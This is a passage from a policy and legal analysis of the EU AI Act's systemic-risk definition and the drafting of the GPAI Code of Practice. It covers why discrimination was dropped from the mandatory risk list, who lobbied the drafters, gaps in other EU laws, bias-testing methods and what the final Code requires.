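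Some lawyers also leave out the opening phrase of Article 3(65), as the negotiators' letter did. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, quotes the definition from "a significant impact" onwards and treats it as a test of whether a model poses systemic risk. Other scholars blame the definition itself. Karathanasis, in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, finds that terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" are unclear and partly redundant, and that they can cause confusion about where a risk comes from. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, goes further and argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law by making systemic risk a flexible category.

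Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, apply the narrow reading to privacy and fairness. They write that privacy risks fall under Article 55 only to the extent that the risks can be shown to arise from high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect across the EU and spread along the value chain. A footnote adds that there is "considerable uncertainty" about the definition, including whether a risk has to meet all of its requirements. Like the negotiators, they think that the question of what a systemic risk is has been confused with the question of which duties are appropriate, but they attribute the confusion to the Act, whereas the negotiators blamed the drafters of the Code.

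The most detailed legal work on these rules is the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law, which researchers at the University of Cambridge and the Institute for Law & AI launched in April 2026. It began with the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), contributors set out the strongest arguments on each side of an unclear provision and say openly when they prefer one side. The Commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". He was speaking about the rules in general, but the description fits Article 3(65) especially well.

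Hacker and colleagues propose amending the Act, rather than continuing to interpret it, so that it defines systemic risk by the harm alone and states separately which models fall under Article 55. Legislators could still limit the duties to the largest models, for example to spare small companies, without implying that weaker models can't cause systemic harm. They would also drop the requirement of a significant impact on the EU market, which is a second obstacle to covering harms to rights if "market" means only commerce. Discrimination can probably meet that requirement, since biased hiring and lending keep people out of jobs and credit, but damage to democratic debate is harder to express in economic terms.

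## Can the model's maker deal with rights harms, or should other laws?

The chairs also had a practical reason for shortening the mandatory list, as they thought some of the omitted risks were "better addressed" by the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Even someone who prefers the broad reading of Article 3(65) could find this persuasive, since it makes little sense for two companies to do the same check.

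The chairs' argument is legally weak. Article 55 has no general exception for systemic risks that other laws cover, and *Civil society's urgent warning* pointed out that a provider has to assess such risks whatever duties other companies have. Hacker and colleagues discuss the one situation in which the Act lets compliance with another law count. For models built into very large platforms or search engines, Recital 118 presumes that the DSA's risk assessment satisfies the matching AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. The legislators included no similar presumption for the GDPR or for the rules on AI systems. The chairs' argument could still be right as policy, though, if the other laws do catch these harms.

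### The case for relying on other laws

Whether a model discriminates depends heavily on its use. Considering a person's age is sensible when a model helps a doctor choose a dose, but may be illegal when it helps an employer choose whom to interview. A model's provider can't foresee every use, while the employer knows what the job requires and who applied, and can compare the results for different groups. Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests support this point, because the bias appeared when realistic details about the company were included.

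The legislators also wrote part of the Act for such cases. The European Commission's *AI Act* page cites unfair hiring decisions as a reason for the law and lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use.

Hacker and colleagues report that critics of the DSA worry overlapping laws will produce duplicate or conflicting risk assessments and hold back innovation. But having the provider test its model could also save money. If 500 companies build on a biased model, each has to discover the fault and work around it, when one test by the provider might have caught it. The companies' products would still need testing, but the provider's test can make that cheaper.

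### Gaps in the AI Act's rules on systems

In March 2025, CDT responded to the chairs by going through the laws one by one. It began with the AI Act, whose protections for fundamental rights apply mostly to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or credit scoring. The Act classifies systems by their use, so a product can run on one of the most powerful models and still not have to be checked for bias.

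Even for high-risk systems, CDT found limits in three duties:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The company that builds the system must consider risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information. CDT argued that this leaves out risks that come from the underlying model, because redesigning the system doesn't change the model.
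- **Data governance (Article 10).** The builder must examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination. CDT argued that this duty has effect only if the same company provides both the system and the model.
- **Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27).** Only public authorities and some private organisations have to do one before using a system.

CDT overstated the first two limits. A company that builds a hiring tool can make design choices such as hiding names and photographs from the model, restricting it to checking qualifications, or switching to another model. Article 10 also applies to the builder's own data, and it still covers testing data if the builder does no training.

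But hiding names won't help if the model reacts to an applicant's dialect. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps between groups to below 2.5% by adjusting the patterns inside the models that corresponded to race and gender. A downstream provider can't do that if it can reach the model only through the model maker's servers.

### What downstream providers could see

A company that can't change a model could still plan around its faults if it knew about them. In the third draft's transparency section, the European Commission published a form that every signatory would fill in for its model. Signatories would describe any methods they had used to deal with three problems in the training data: illegal or harmful content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery; personal data; and identifiable biases. The recommended length for each answer was 200 to 300 words.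 Because these questions were about methods, a provider could complete the form without revealing how biased its model was.

Downstream providers would not automatically have received even these answers. Hugging Face objected that companies need such information to judge where they can safely use a model and what extra tests to run.

The draft also included a catch-all commitment that signatories would give downstream providers any additional information they needed to understand a model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. CDT doubted that companies would do this unless the Code compelled them. Because it was a commitment, the builder of a high-risk hiring tool could have relied on it to ask about bias. A downstream company with no duty to check for bias would have had a weaker claim.

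### Gaps in the other three laws

**The GDPR** leaves the smallest gap, at least for privacy. It applies to companies of any size that handle personal data, including providers that collect it to train a model. CDT complained that nobody had settled how the GDPR's principles, such as using no more personal data than necessary, apply to AI models. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, set out when a model counts as anonymous and so falls outside the GDPR. The authorities decide case by case, and the Board let providers choose safeguards from a list that isn't exhaustive.

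CDT wanted the Code to turn those safeguards into a common standard. That is a good argument for guidance on privacy, but a weaker one for putting privacy on the mandatory list, because the authorities can already investigate and fine a provider. The GDPR does much less about discrimination than about privacy.

The DSA covers discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights, but only on very large platforms and search engines. A company that only develops models has no duty under it to assess these risks. CDT also cited an early analysis of the platforms' first risk reports, which found that the platforms had focused on users' behavior and neglected the design of their services, including their algorithms.

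Hacker and colleagues use Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, as an example of where the Digital Services Act (DSA) does apply. Grok produced non-consensual intimate imagery on a large scale, and X is large enough to fall under the DSA's risk rules. Those rules would not have covered the same image generator in a separate app with few users.

**The DMA** is the least useful of the four. It regulates a few very large technology companies, mainly to keep digital markets open to competition, and does not cover every major provider of AI models. It does not require the companies it covers to assess risks to fundamental rights. Its limits on how they combine personal data from different services help privacy a little, but it is hard to see how the chairs expected the DMA to deal with discrimination or sexual-abuse imagery.

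### One model in a hiring tool and a chatbot

Suppose a model in the top class responds differently to people who write in a dialect spoken mainly by an ethnic minority. One company uses the model in a tool that ranks job applications, and the tool marks down applicants who write in the dialect. Another uses the model in a general chatbot, which steers speakers of the dialect towards lower-paid jobs when they ask for careers advice.

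| | Hiring tool | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Status under the AI Act | High-risk, with duties from 2 December 2027 | Usually not high-risk |
| Company that builds the product | Must manage risks to fundamental rights and examine its data for bias | Must make clear that people are dealing with AI, but need not check for bias |
| Organisation or person using it | A public employer must assess the effect on rights, but most private employers need not | No duty to check |
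| DSA risk assessment | Not required | Required only if the chatbot is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine |
| Model's provider, under the third draft | Must assess discrimination only if it decides that the risk meets the selection test | Same |

A rejected applicant can also sue the employer under discrimination law, but only after realizing that something went wrong. The chatbot's users are worse off, because nobody has refused them a job and each piece of advice may look reasonable by itself. The pattern appears only when someone compares many conversations or tests the model, and the AI Act's rules on systems don't require either company to do that for a chatbot.

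In a third case, between these two, a small employer pastes CVs into the general chatbot and asks it for a shortlist. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that turns a general system to a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on the builder's duties. The chatbot company must then give the employer documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of service could therefore leave the employer responsible for finding the bias, with no right to the documents that would help.

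### What the AI Omnibus changed

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus. The amendment weakened the chairs' argument about discrimination but strengthened their argument about CSAM and NCII.

The high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment were due to start on 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. Legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In December 2026, the company behind the hiring tool therefore still has almost a year before the Act requires it to check for bias, while the duties on models with systemic risk already apply.

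The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start don't have to comply until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale to private employers for years without these checks.

The Omnibus narrows the information gap that CDT described. Companies that supply a model for a high-risk system will have to agree in writing on the information and technical access the system's builder needs, and can be fined if they break this rule. Providers of open-source general-purpose models are not exempt. But the rule is in the delayed part of the Act, and it won't help the makers of ordinary chatbots.

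For sexual-abuse imagery, the Omnibus added a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission's *AI Act* page lists it as the ninth prohibited practice. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* includes the ban among the changes to the Commission's original proposal of November 2025. A company may not put an AI system on the EU market in either of these cases:

1. The system's purpose is to generate CSAM or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.
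2. Such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Using any system for the purpose of making such images is also illegal under the ban.

The ban is a better tool against these images than the mandatory list would have been. It applies to models of any size, so it covers small image generators that fall outside the systemic-risk rules. The maximum fine is also higher, at 7% of a company's worldwide turnover versus 3% for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The chairs were right that another law could do more, but that law did not yet exist when they made the argument.

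The ban covers AI systems, so it is less clear whether it applies when a developer publishes only a model and leaves others to build the system around it.

### How a provider would test for rights harms

Both sides' arguments depend partly on whether a provider can learn anything useful by testing a model before anyone builds a product on it. For discrimination, the simplest method is a set of standard questions. Each question in BBQ, a benchmark that Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, describes a situation involving people from two social groups, and the model has to identify which of them did something. In half of the questions, the description doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is that it can't be determined. If the model regularly picks the person who fits a stereotype, it is biased. The other half contain the answer and test whether the model still responds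 according to the stereotype.

Such questions are cheap to run but far from real use. A closer test works like this:

1. The provider writes several hundred job applications.
2. It makes copies that differ only in one detail, such as the applicant's name or dialect.
3. It asks the model to choose whom to interview, using the kind of instructions and company background that a real employer would supply.
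4. It compares how often the model picks each version.

The provider can repeat this for loans, housing and careers advice. It won't cover every use, but it can catch a fault that would affect many products, such as the reaction to dialect described above.

Tests on real people's records are harder, because European data protection law tightly restricts the use of information on ethnicity, health and similar traits. The Omnibus now lets model providers use such data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. It states that this permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

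The joint letter's signatories cited the MLCommons hazard taxonomy, which is part of a benchmark called AILuminate. Its twelve categories include child sexual exploitation, privacy, hate and weapons of mass destruction. Testers send the model prompts designed to draw out each kind of harmful answer and measure how often it gives one, so the same procedure can cover both rights harms and weapons. It works better for child sexual abuse material and privacy than for discrimination, since a model can give a minority applicant a lower score without writing anything hateful.

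Much of the work to stop a model from producing child abuse images happens before training, when providers remove such images from the dataset. Software compares a digital fingerprint of each image with those of known abuse images. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise a type of content, can flag images that nobody has catalogued. Even if providers remove all of these, a model that has learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two. Providers therefore also train models to refuse such requests, and they filter the outputs.

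The Omnibus lists data cleaning, refusal training and output filters among the possible safeguards. The builder of a product can add a filter, but the model's provider has to clean the original training data. So even where the law regulates the product, part of the remedy depends on the provider.

Testing whether a model will generate CSAM is legally risky because the test could itself produce illegal material. The Omnibus accepts legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban, where national law provides a defence.

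### Can there be an unacceptable level of discrimination?

CDT wanted an unacceptable tier for fundamental rights, as for the four mandatory risks, but did not propose a figure. One possible figure comes from the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, under which regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group.

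Suppose a model picks 50% of applicants from one group for interview and 38% from another with equivalent applications. The second rate is 76% of the first, so the model fails a test that requires at least 80%. If the rates are 90% and 78%, the gap is still 12 percentage points, but the ratio is 87% and the model passes. A provider would have to decide whether the gap or the ratio matters more, and which groups, languages and tasks to include.

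Any threshold for discrimination also involves a choice between kinds of fairness. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that, except in special cases, a risk score can't meet three reasonable standards of fairness at once. The first is that a given score should mean the same thing for every group. The second is that, among people for whom the predicted outcome happens, the average score should be the same in every group. The third is that the same should hold among people for whom it doesn't happen. The standards conflict when the outcome is more common in one group than in another.

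A tier for rights harms is still possible. The tiers for weapons and cyberattack also need judgement, for example about when a model can match a state's hackers. Matched applications also avoid some of the mathematical problem, because the applicants in them are equally qualified by design.

The greater difference is in what happens after a model exceeds a limit. A provider whose model fails a bias test would normally adjust it and test again, whereas the ability to help build a weapon may be hard to remove, so the provider may have to withhold the model or guard it heavily. An unacceptable tier for discrimination would therefore work more like a quality check before release than a permanent red line, though it would still stop a provider from releasing a model that had failed. The ban on CSAM and NCII already works in a similar way, using a standard of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards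 rather than a numerical threshold.

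## Who had influence over the drafting

The drafters took discrimination off the mandatory list in March 2025, and there are three main explanations. Safety researchers may have persuaded the chairs to concentrate on catastrophic risks, companies and governments may have pushed for a shorter Code, or the drafters may have concluded that the Act required the change. The first explanation has the least support. Google and Microsoft asked for exactly this change, and the drafters had a legal argument for it, so the other two are plausible and could both be true. Nobody outside the process can say how much each mattered, because the meetings were closed and most written comments remain unpublished.

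### How participants could comment

Most participants had to rely on written surveys. In the *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), they rated the whole draft from 1 (dissatisfied) to 5 (highly satisfied) and could add up to 2,000 characters (roughly 300 words) of general comment. They could comment on particular measures in separate sections. The drafters can't have learned much about the list of risks from the ratings, since someone who wanted privacy added and someone who wanted discrimination removed might both have rated the draft 2.

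Corporate Europe Observatory published the fullest account of the meetings, *Coded for Privileged Access*, with the German organisation LobbyControl on 30 April 2025. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on politics. They interviewed insiders, some anonymous, and analysed lobbying papers that companies had sent to member states. The account is one-sided, because most of the participants it quotes came from civil society and the Commission did not answer the groups' questions before publication.

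According to their sources, participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool that let others vote for them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions but sometimes avoided controversial ones. During meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. To get one of the few speaking slots, they sometimes had to apply before seeing the document under discussion.

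Voting on questions favours groups that can coordinate, but participants had no full list of who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

The pace was also a problem for civil-society organisations, many of which had one or two people following the entire process, while large companies had whole policy teams. MediaLaws adds that the timetable disadvantaged disabled people, single mothers and anyone else who couldn't review drafts full-time. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier.

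### Who got to talk to the chairs

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list, which also included European companies such as Mistral. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the AI Office had committed to sending them the minutes but never did.

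The Act partly supports treating providers differently. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite them to "participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Only providers can sign the Code, and they know the most about how their models work. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all. Even so, the companies the Code would regulate had several opportunities to talk directly with its drafters that the people it was meant to protect did not have.

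Civil society had its own workshop on 24 March 2025, thirteen days after the third draft came out and six days before comments closed. BEUC was grateful for it and praised the chairs' "openness and constructive approach" throughout the process. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 was less satisfied, because the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible. The workshop came too late to influence the third draft, but MediaLaws is wrong to say that civil society had no such workshop.

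Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but this did not give them control over the text, because participants never voted on it and the chairs did not have to reach a consensus.

Outside consultants may also have had some influence. The Commission hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank, to support the AI Office. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. All three had links to model providers:

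- Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024.
- Intellera belonged to Accenture, which described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying corporate members.

That June, Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups had taken the matter to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such links do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. Someone who summarises hundreds of comments can change how important an objection looks. The investigators did not show that the consultants had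 done this.

### The threatened walkout

Pulse-Z reported that a few academics and people from non-profit organisations were considering a walkout because they felt that nobody was listening. Its article is a reworded version of an earlier story from an outlet it doesn't name. The article is a poor source for anyone's exact words because quotations and terms were reworded too. For example, the Code's "large-scale illegal discrimination" becomes "lots of illegal discrimination".

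The main claim is still credible. One civil-society representative described the same dilemma to Corporate Europe Observatory, saying that staying would help to legitimise the result but leaving might weaken the Code. Reporters Without Borders left the negotiations on 2 April 2025. According to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*, the group blamed the lack of safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry's "overwhelming influence".

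The Pulse-Z article describes discrimination as still on the main list and mentions the Paris AI summit of February 2025, so the discontent began before the third draft. In that article, Karine Caunes of Digihumanism and Sarah Andrew of Avaaz criticised the process. Both stayed involved, and Caunes and Avaaz signed the joint letter in March. Even that letter, *Civil society’s urgent warning*, acknowledged the chairs' efforts.

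### Did safety researchers persuade the chairs?

The AI Office chose several chairs and vice-chairs who were already worried about extreme risks. That probably helps explain why CBRN risks and loss of control were on the list from the beginning and stayed there when Hugging Face called them speculative.

But the same people kept discrimination on the mandatory list in the first two drafts, so their views on catastrophe can't by themselves explain why they removed it between December and March.

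There is also little sign that safety groups asked for a shorter list of risks. Pulse-Z describes a letter to the chairs from a coalition that included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI. The coalition wanted compulsory independent checks, more time to examine risky systems before use, thresholds beyond which a model would be too dangerous, and ways of dealing with unforeseen risks. None of these required a shorter list, and the last would have made companies look for more risks.

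Safety researchers also saw themselves as opposing the industry's lobbying. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* reports that Russell and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton joined more than 40 academics and civil-society organisations in a letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on 25 June 2025. The signatories warned that leading providers had "drastically scaled back" transparency and the rigour of their safety testing.

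### What the companies asked for

The most direct evidence of company influence comes from confidential papers that Google and Microsoft sent to member states. Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw the papers, reports that both companies wanted "large-scale, illegal discrimination" moved to the optional risks and used identical wording. The drafters moved it there in the third draft.

The investigators concluded from the wording that the two companies had coordinated their positions, but the companies may instead have copied the same text from a trade association. In either case, two of the largest providers asked for the change before the drafters made it. That doesn't prove that the companies caused it, since the drafters could have agreed with the argument or reached the same view independently.

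Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, lists six papers from Google, including a 102-page paper sent to the economics ministry on 15 January 2025. Microsoft sent the same ministry two papers on 10 February, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025). The third draft appeared a month later. The ministry could pass on the companies' views through the AI Board, but the register doesn't record whether it did.

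The two shorter papers concentrate on other complaints and do not mention discrimination. Microsoft's two-page *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* objected to copyright duties, detailed documentation, six-monthly reports and broad access for outside evaluators. Google's one-page *AI Act Code of Practice*, written for members of the German parliament, called for a fundamental revision and criticised compulsory outside assessments at every stage of development. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted the copyright rules far more strongly than outside evaluation or measures to reduce risk.

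Discrimination may therefore have been a fairly minor request, and so an easy one to grant. The drafters made similar concessions elsewhere in the third draft. For example, they replaced a duty to carry out copyright checks on other people's datasets with one to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Safety researchers had no obvious interest in weaker copyright rules, so the general softening fits pressure from companies better than influence from researchers. It also fits the chairs' own explanation in the European Commission's third draft, that they were simplifying and clarifying the Code.

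Companies did not get everything they wanted. In April 2025, Microsoft sent the German economics ministry *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which asked for harmful manipulation to be moved off the mandatory list too. It gave three reasons:

1. The risk is not specific to a model's high-impact capabilities.
2. It depends on how companies build and deploy a product, so it is hard to measure in the model alone.
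3. The Act already bans manipulative techniques in AI systems.

The first and third closely resemble the reasons the chairs gave in March for shortening the list, yet the chairs kept manipulation in the final text. A provider's request was evidently not enough by itself to get it removed. The decision also makes the legal explanation harder to accept, because the chairs had to judge that manipulation met the capabilities condition and discrimination did not, and they never published a comparison of the two.

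In its paper, Microsoft asked for narrower rules on documenting training data, but it gave CSAM as an example of material that a provider could more clearly identify as unsuitable at the model level. This helps the rights-focused side because at least one large provider thus accepted that the model's maker could do some of the work on CSAM.

### Why companies had leverage

The Code would have governed very little if the largest providers had refused to sign, so even chairs who disliked the companies' arguments had a reason to make concessions. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on whether it would sign. A civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources" if the largest providers refused.

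Companies did not all want the same Code. Hugging Face, which was on the list for the provider workshops, objected to some of the catastrophic risks in the Code and to weaker transparency rules. *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), from twelve industry associations, focuses mainly on competitiveness and paperwork. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* quotes the associations calling the third draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction".

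The complaints continued after the final version. In *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025), the German industry association Bitkom considered the text simpler and closer to the Act than early drafts, but warned of difficult risk checks and a heavy administrative burden. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reported that Google signed while still arguing that the Act and the Code could slow down AI in Europe. Companies have an incentive to call any regulation excessive, so these complaints are weak evidence that the Code was strict, but they do show that providers had not written it to their own specifications.

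### Pressure from Washington

The third draft appeared when relations between the EU and the United States were tense. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said it would be a "terrible mistake" for European countries to put more pressure on American technology companies. The same month, President Trump signed an order threatening tariffs on governments that taxed or fined those companies.

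The Commission was also promising lighter regulation for its own economic reasons. At the Paris summit, Virkkunen said the AI Act would be applied in an innovation-friendly way and that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised the Code a week earlier.

Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, thought this climate might have affected the text. He told Meyer (2025), in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, that there was pressure from the United States and that it would be "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration. Benifei knew the Act well and had just met the AI Office's experts, but he was also the first signatory of the negotiators' *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025). He offered a political judgement and did not point to any instruction to the chairs.

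In public, however, Virkkunen maintained that the EU applied its technology rules equally to companies from every country, and Competition Commissioner Teresa Ribera said the EU could not "transact on human rights". Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, told Meyer that the negotiators' letter made a strong point about the law's scope and that the drafters would keep talking to everyone involved.

The most explicit American intervention came too late to have influenced the third draft. Euronews (2025) reported on 30 April that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, adds that the Mission called the Code too burdensome and wanted a pause in implementing the Act.

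Late pressure may still help explain why discrimination never returned to the mandatory list. After his meeting in March, Benifei was optimistic that the drafters would reverse the changes. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. The Commission then held workshops on 2 and 3 July to persuade companies to sign. The final text, which included some last-minute changes, came out a week later. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) called that text more balanced than earlier drafts but criticised the "closed-doors process" with industry and said private interests had still come first.

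### Did the drafters' reading of the law decide it?

Some evidence supports the chairs' legal explanation. They had already made a link to high-impact capabilities one of their criteria in December 2024, before Google sent its 102-page paper and Microsoft sent its comments on the second draft. CDT, which opposed the result, also attributed the third draft's treatment of rights harms to a narrow interpretation of the Act. The safety and security chairs and vice-chairs repeated this narrow view in their statement on the final Code, when they were no longer negotiating the text.

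In December, though, the drafters had used this criterion and kept discrimination anyway. Over the following eleven weeks, they turned the criterion into a strict condition. They had warned in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that "significant updates will likely occur", so the change was not suspicious in itself. Participants' comments, legal advice or the companies' objections could have prompted it.

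Legal advice may have been especially important. The lawyers among the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs all belonged to the working group on transparency and copyright, and the AI Office advised the chairs on the law. The AI Office had argued in December that the meaning of systemic risk should be the same for every provider. If the narrow reading came from the AI Office, the chairs could have adopted it in good faith without any company persuading them. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, which was under political pressure to make the Code lighter. The advice is not public, so it is impossible to tell whether that pressure affected it.

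The companies' request was also partly a legal argument that the Code went beyond the Act. A chair who accepted this argument might call the decision a matter of law, while a critic could fairly call it successful lobbying.

### What remains unpublished

Researchers have tried to get the documents that could help to separate these explanations. In December 2025, Mateus Carvalho used AsktheEU, a website for requesting documents from EU institutions, to ask for participants' comments and records of the meetings. After the Commission described what it held, his revised request gave these approximate numbers:

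| Type of document | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions to the opening consultation | 427 |
| Feedback forms on the first draft | 354 |
| General feedback forms on the second draft | 229 |
| Forms on the second draft for the working group on risk identification and assessment | 150 |
| General feedback forms on the third draft | 158 |
| Forms on the third draft for the same working group | 107 |
| Minutes of workshops | 5 |

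The 150 forms on the second draft for the risk working group are probably the most useful, because participants wrote them just before discrimination was removed from the mandatory list. They could show how many participants wanted the change and whether any of those participants were safety organisations.

In February 2026, the Commission asked Carvalho to limit his request to 15 documents. He replied that this was too few for meaningful research and offered to exclude comments on copyright and transparency. The Commission later sent three replies with 17 attachments in total.

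Some participants, including CDT Europe, BEUC and Hugging Face, have published their comments, but they may not be typical. Alexander Peukert, one of the chairs, has also made his contacts public in Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*. However, he was responsible for copyright, so his meetings don't show whom the drafters of the risk list met. The chairs and vice-chairs also signed confidentiality declarations, which prevent them from disclosing details of the drafting before 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval.

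## What the final text requires

The final Code of July 2025 does not put discrimination back on the mandatory list, but it does change what a company must do about unlisted risks. The third draft had companies consider those risks "as appropriate", while the final text requires them to follow a set procedure and describe it to the AI Office. The procedure still ends with the disputed question of whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and the company is still the first to answer it.

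### Two routes to a systemic risk

The procedure is Measure 2.1 of the safety and security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. It has two routes, and every signatory has to follow both.

Under one route, signatories "will identify" the four risks on the mandatory list without applying any test. The final text calls these "specified" risks, and they are CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A company can't skip manipulation by arguing, as Microsoft did in April 2025, that the risk has little to do with a model's advanced capabilities. It may conclude that its model poses little risk of manipulation, but only after assessing that risk.

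The other route covers everything else and has three steps:

1. The company compiles a list of risks that could stem from its model and could be systemic. It bases the list on five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list.
3. It uses that analysis to identify which of the risks are systemic.

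When compiling the list, the company must consider published research, what it knows about its own model and similar ones, past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office and the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office therefore has some influence over the list. If the Office circulated evidence that language models recommend worse loan terms to some ethnic groups, signatories would have to consider it, although they could still disagree about what it meant.

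### What goes on the list

Appendix 1.1 names the five types of risk and gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list. The examples cover every issue the rights-focused groups had campaigned on, namely non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). They also include public mental health, non-human welfare, the concentration of power, major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure.

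"Will draw upon" is firmer than the third draft's "for potential consideration", but it doesn't clearly oblige a company to put every example on its list. A company that makes a coding model might leave out non-human welfare because it sees no plausible way for the model to harm animals. Leaving out discrimination would be much harder to defend, because a risk qualifies if it "could" stem from the model and be systemic, and researchers have been publishing evidence of bias in language models for years.

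A recital in the chapter's preamble also limits a company's freedom in interpreting the appendix. In cases of doubt, signatories should read it in good faith and in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. The Act's definition of risk includes probability, so a company should give weight to likely harms as well as extreme ones, as CDT Europe had wanted.

### The test for a systemic risk

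Appendix 1.2 contains the test that decides what stays on the list. It has three "essential characteristics", all from Article 3(65):

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

The third draft had singled out specificity as a condition for adding a risk. The final text adds the other two parts of the definition, so the test as written is no easier to pass than before. However, the Code does not define "specific" and refers to the Act for its meaning. If the Court of Justice adopted the broad reading of Article 3(65), the test would become easier to pass without any amendment to the Code. The Commission's guidance could also make it easier or harder to pass, because signatories accept that they must read the chapter in line with that guidance.

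Six "contributing characteristics" follow, four of which carry over from the earlier drafts: speed, cascading effects, difficulty of reversal and asymmetric impact. The other two are that the risk increases with a model's capabilities and that it increases with the model's reach. Samwald and colleagues do not say how many of the six a risk must have, and the contrast with the "essential" characteristics suggests that no particular one is required. That makes it easier for discrimination to qualify, since it fits speed and asymmetric impact poorly.

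The two groups overlap. On the middle reading that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, a risk is "specific" if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models. But the drafters list "increases with model capabilities" as only a contributing characteristic. A company's lawyers could argue that "specific" must therefore mean something stricter, such as a risk that weaker models don't pose at all.

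But that stricter meaning would also exclude most of the mandatory list. A more sensible reading is that any increase in risk with capability counts as a contributing characteristic, while only a significant increase satisfies the essential one. The drafters could have prevented the argument by saying so in the text.

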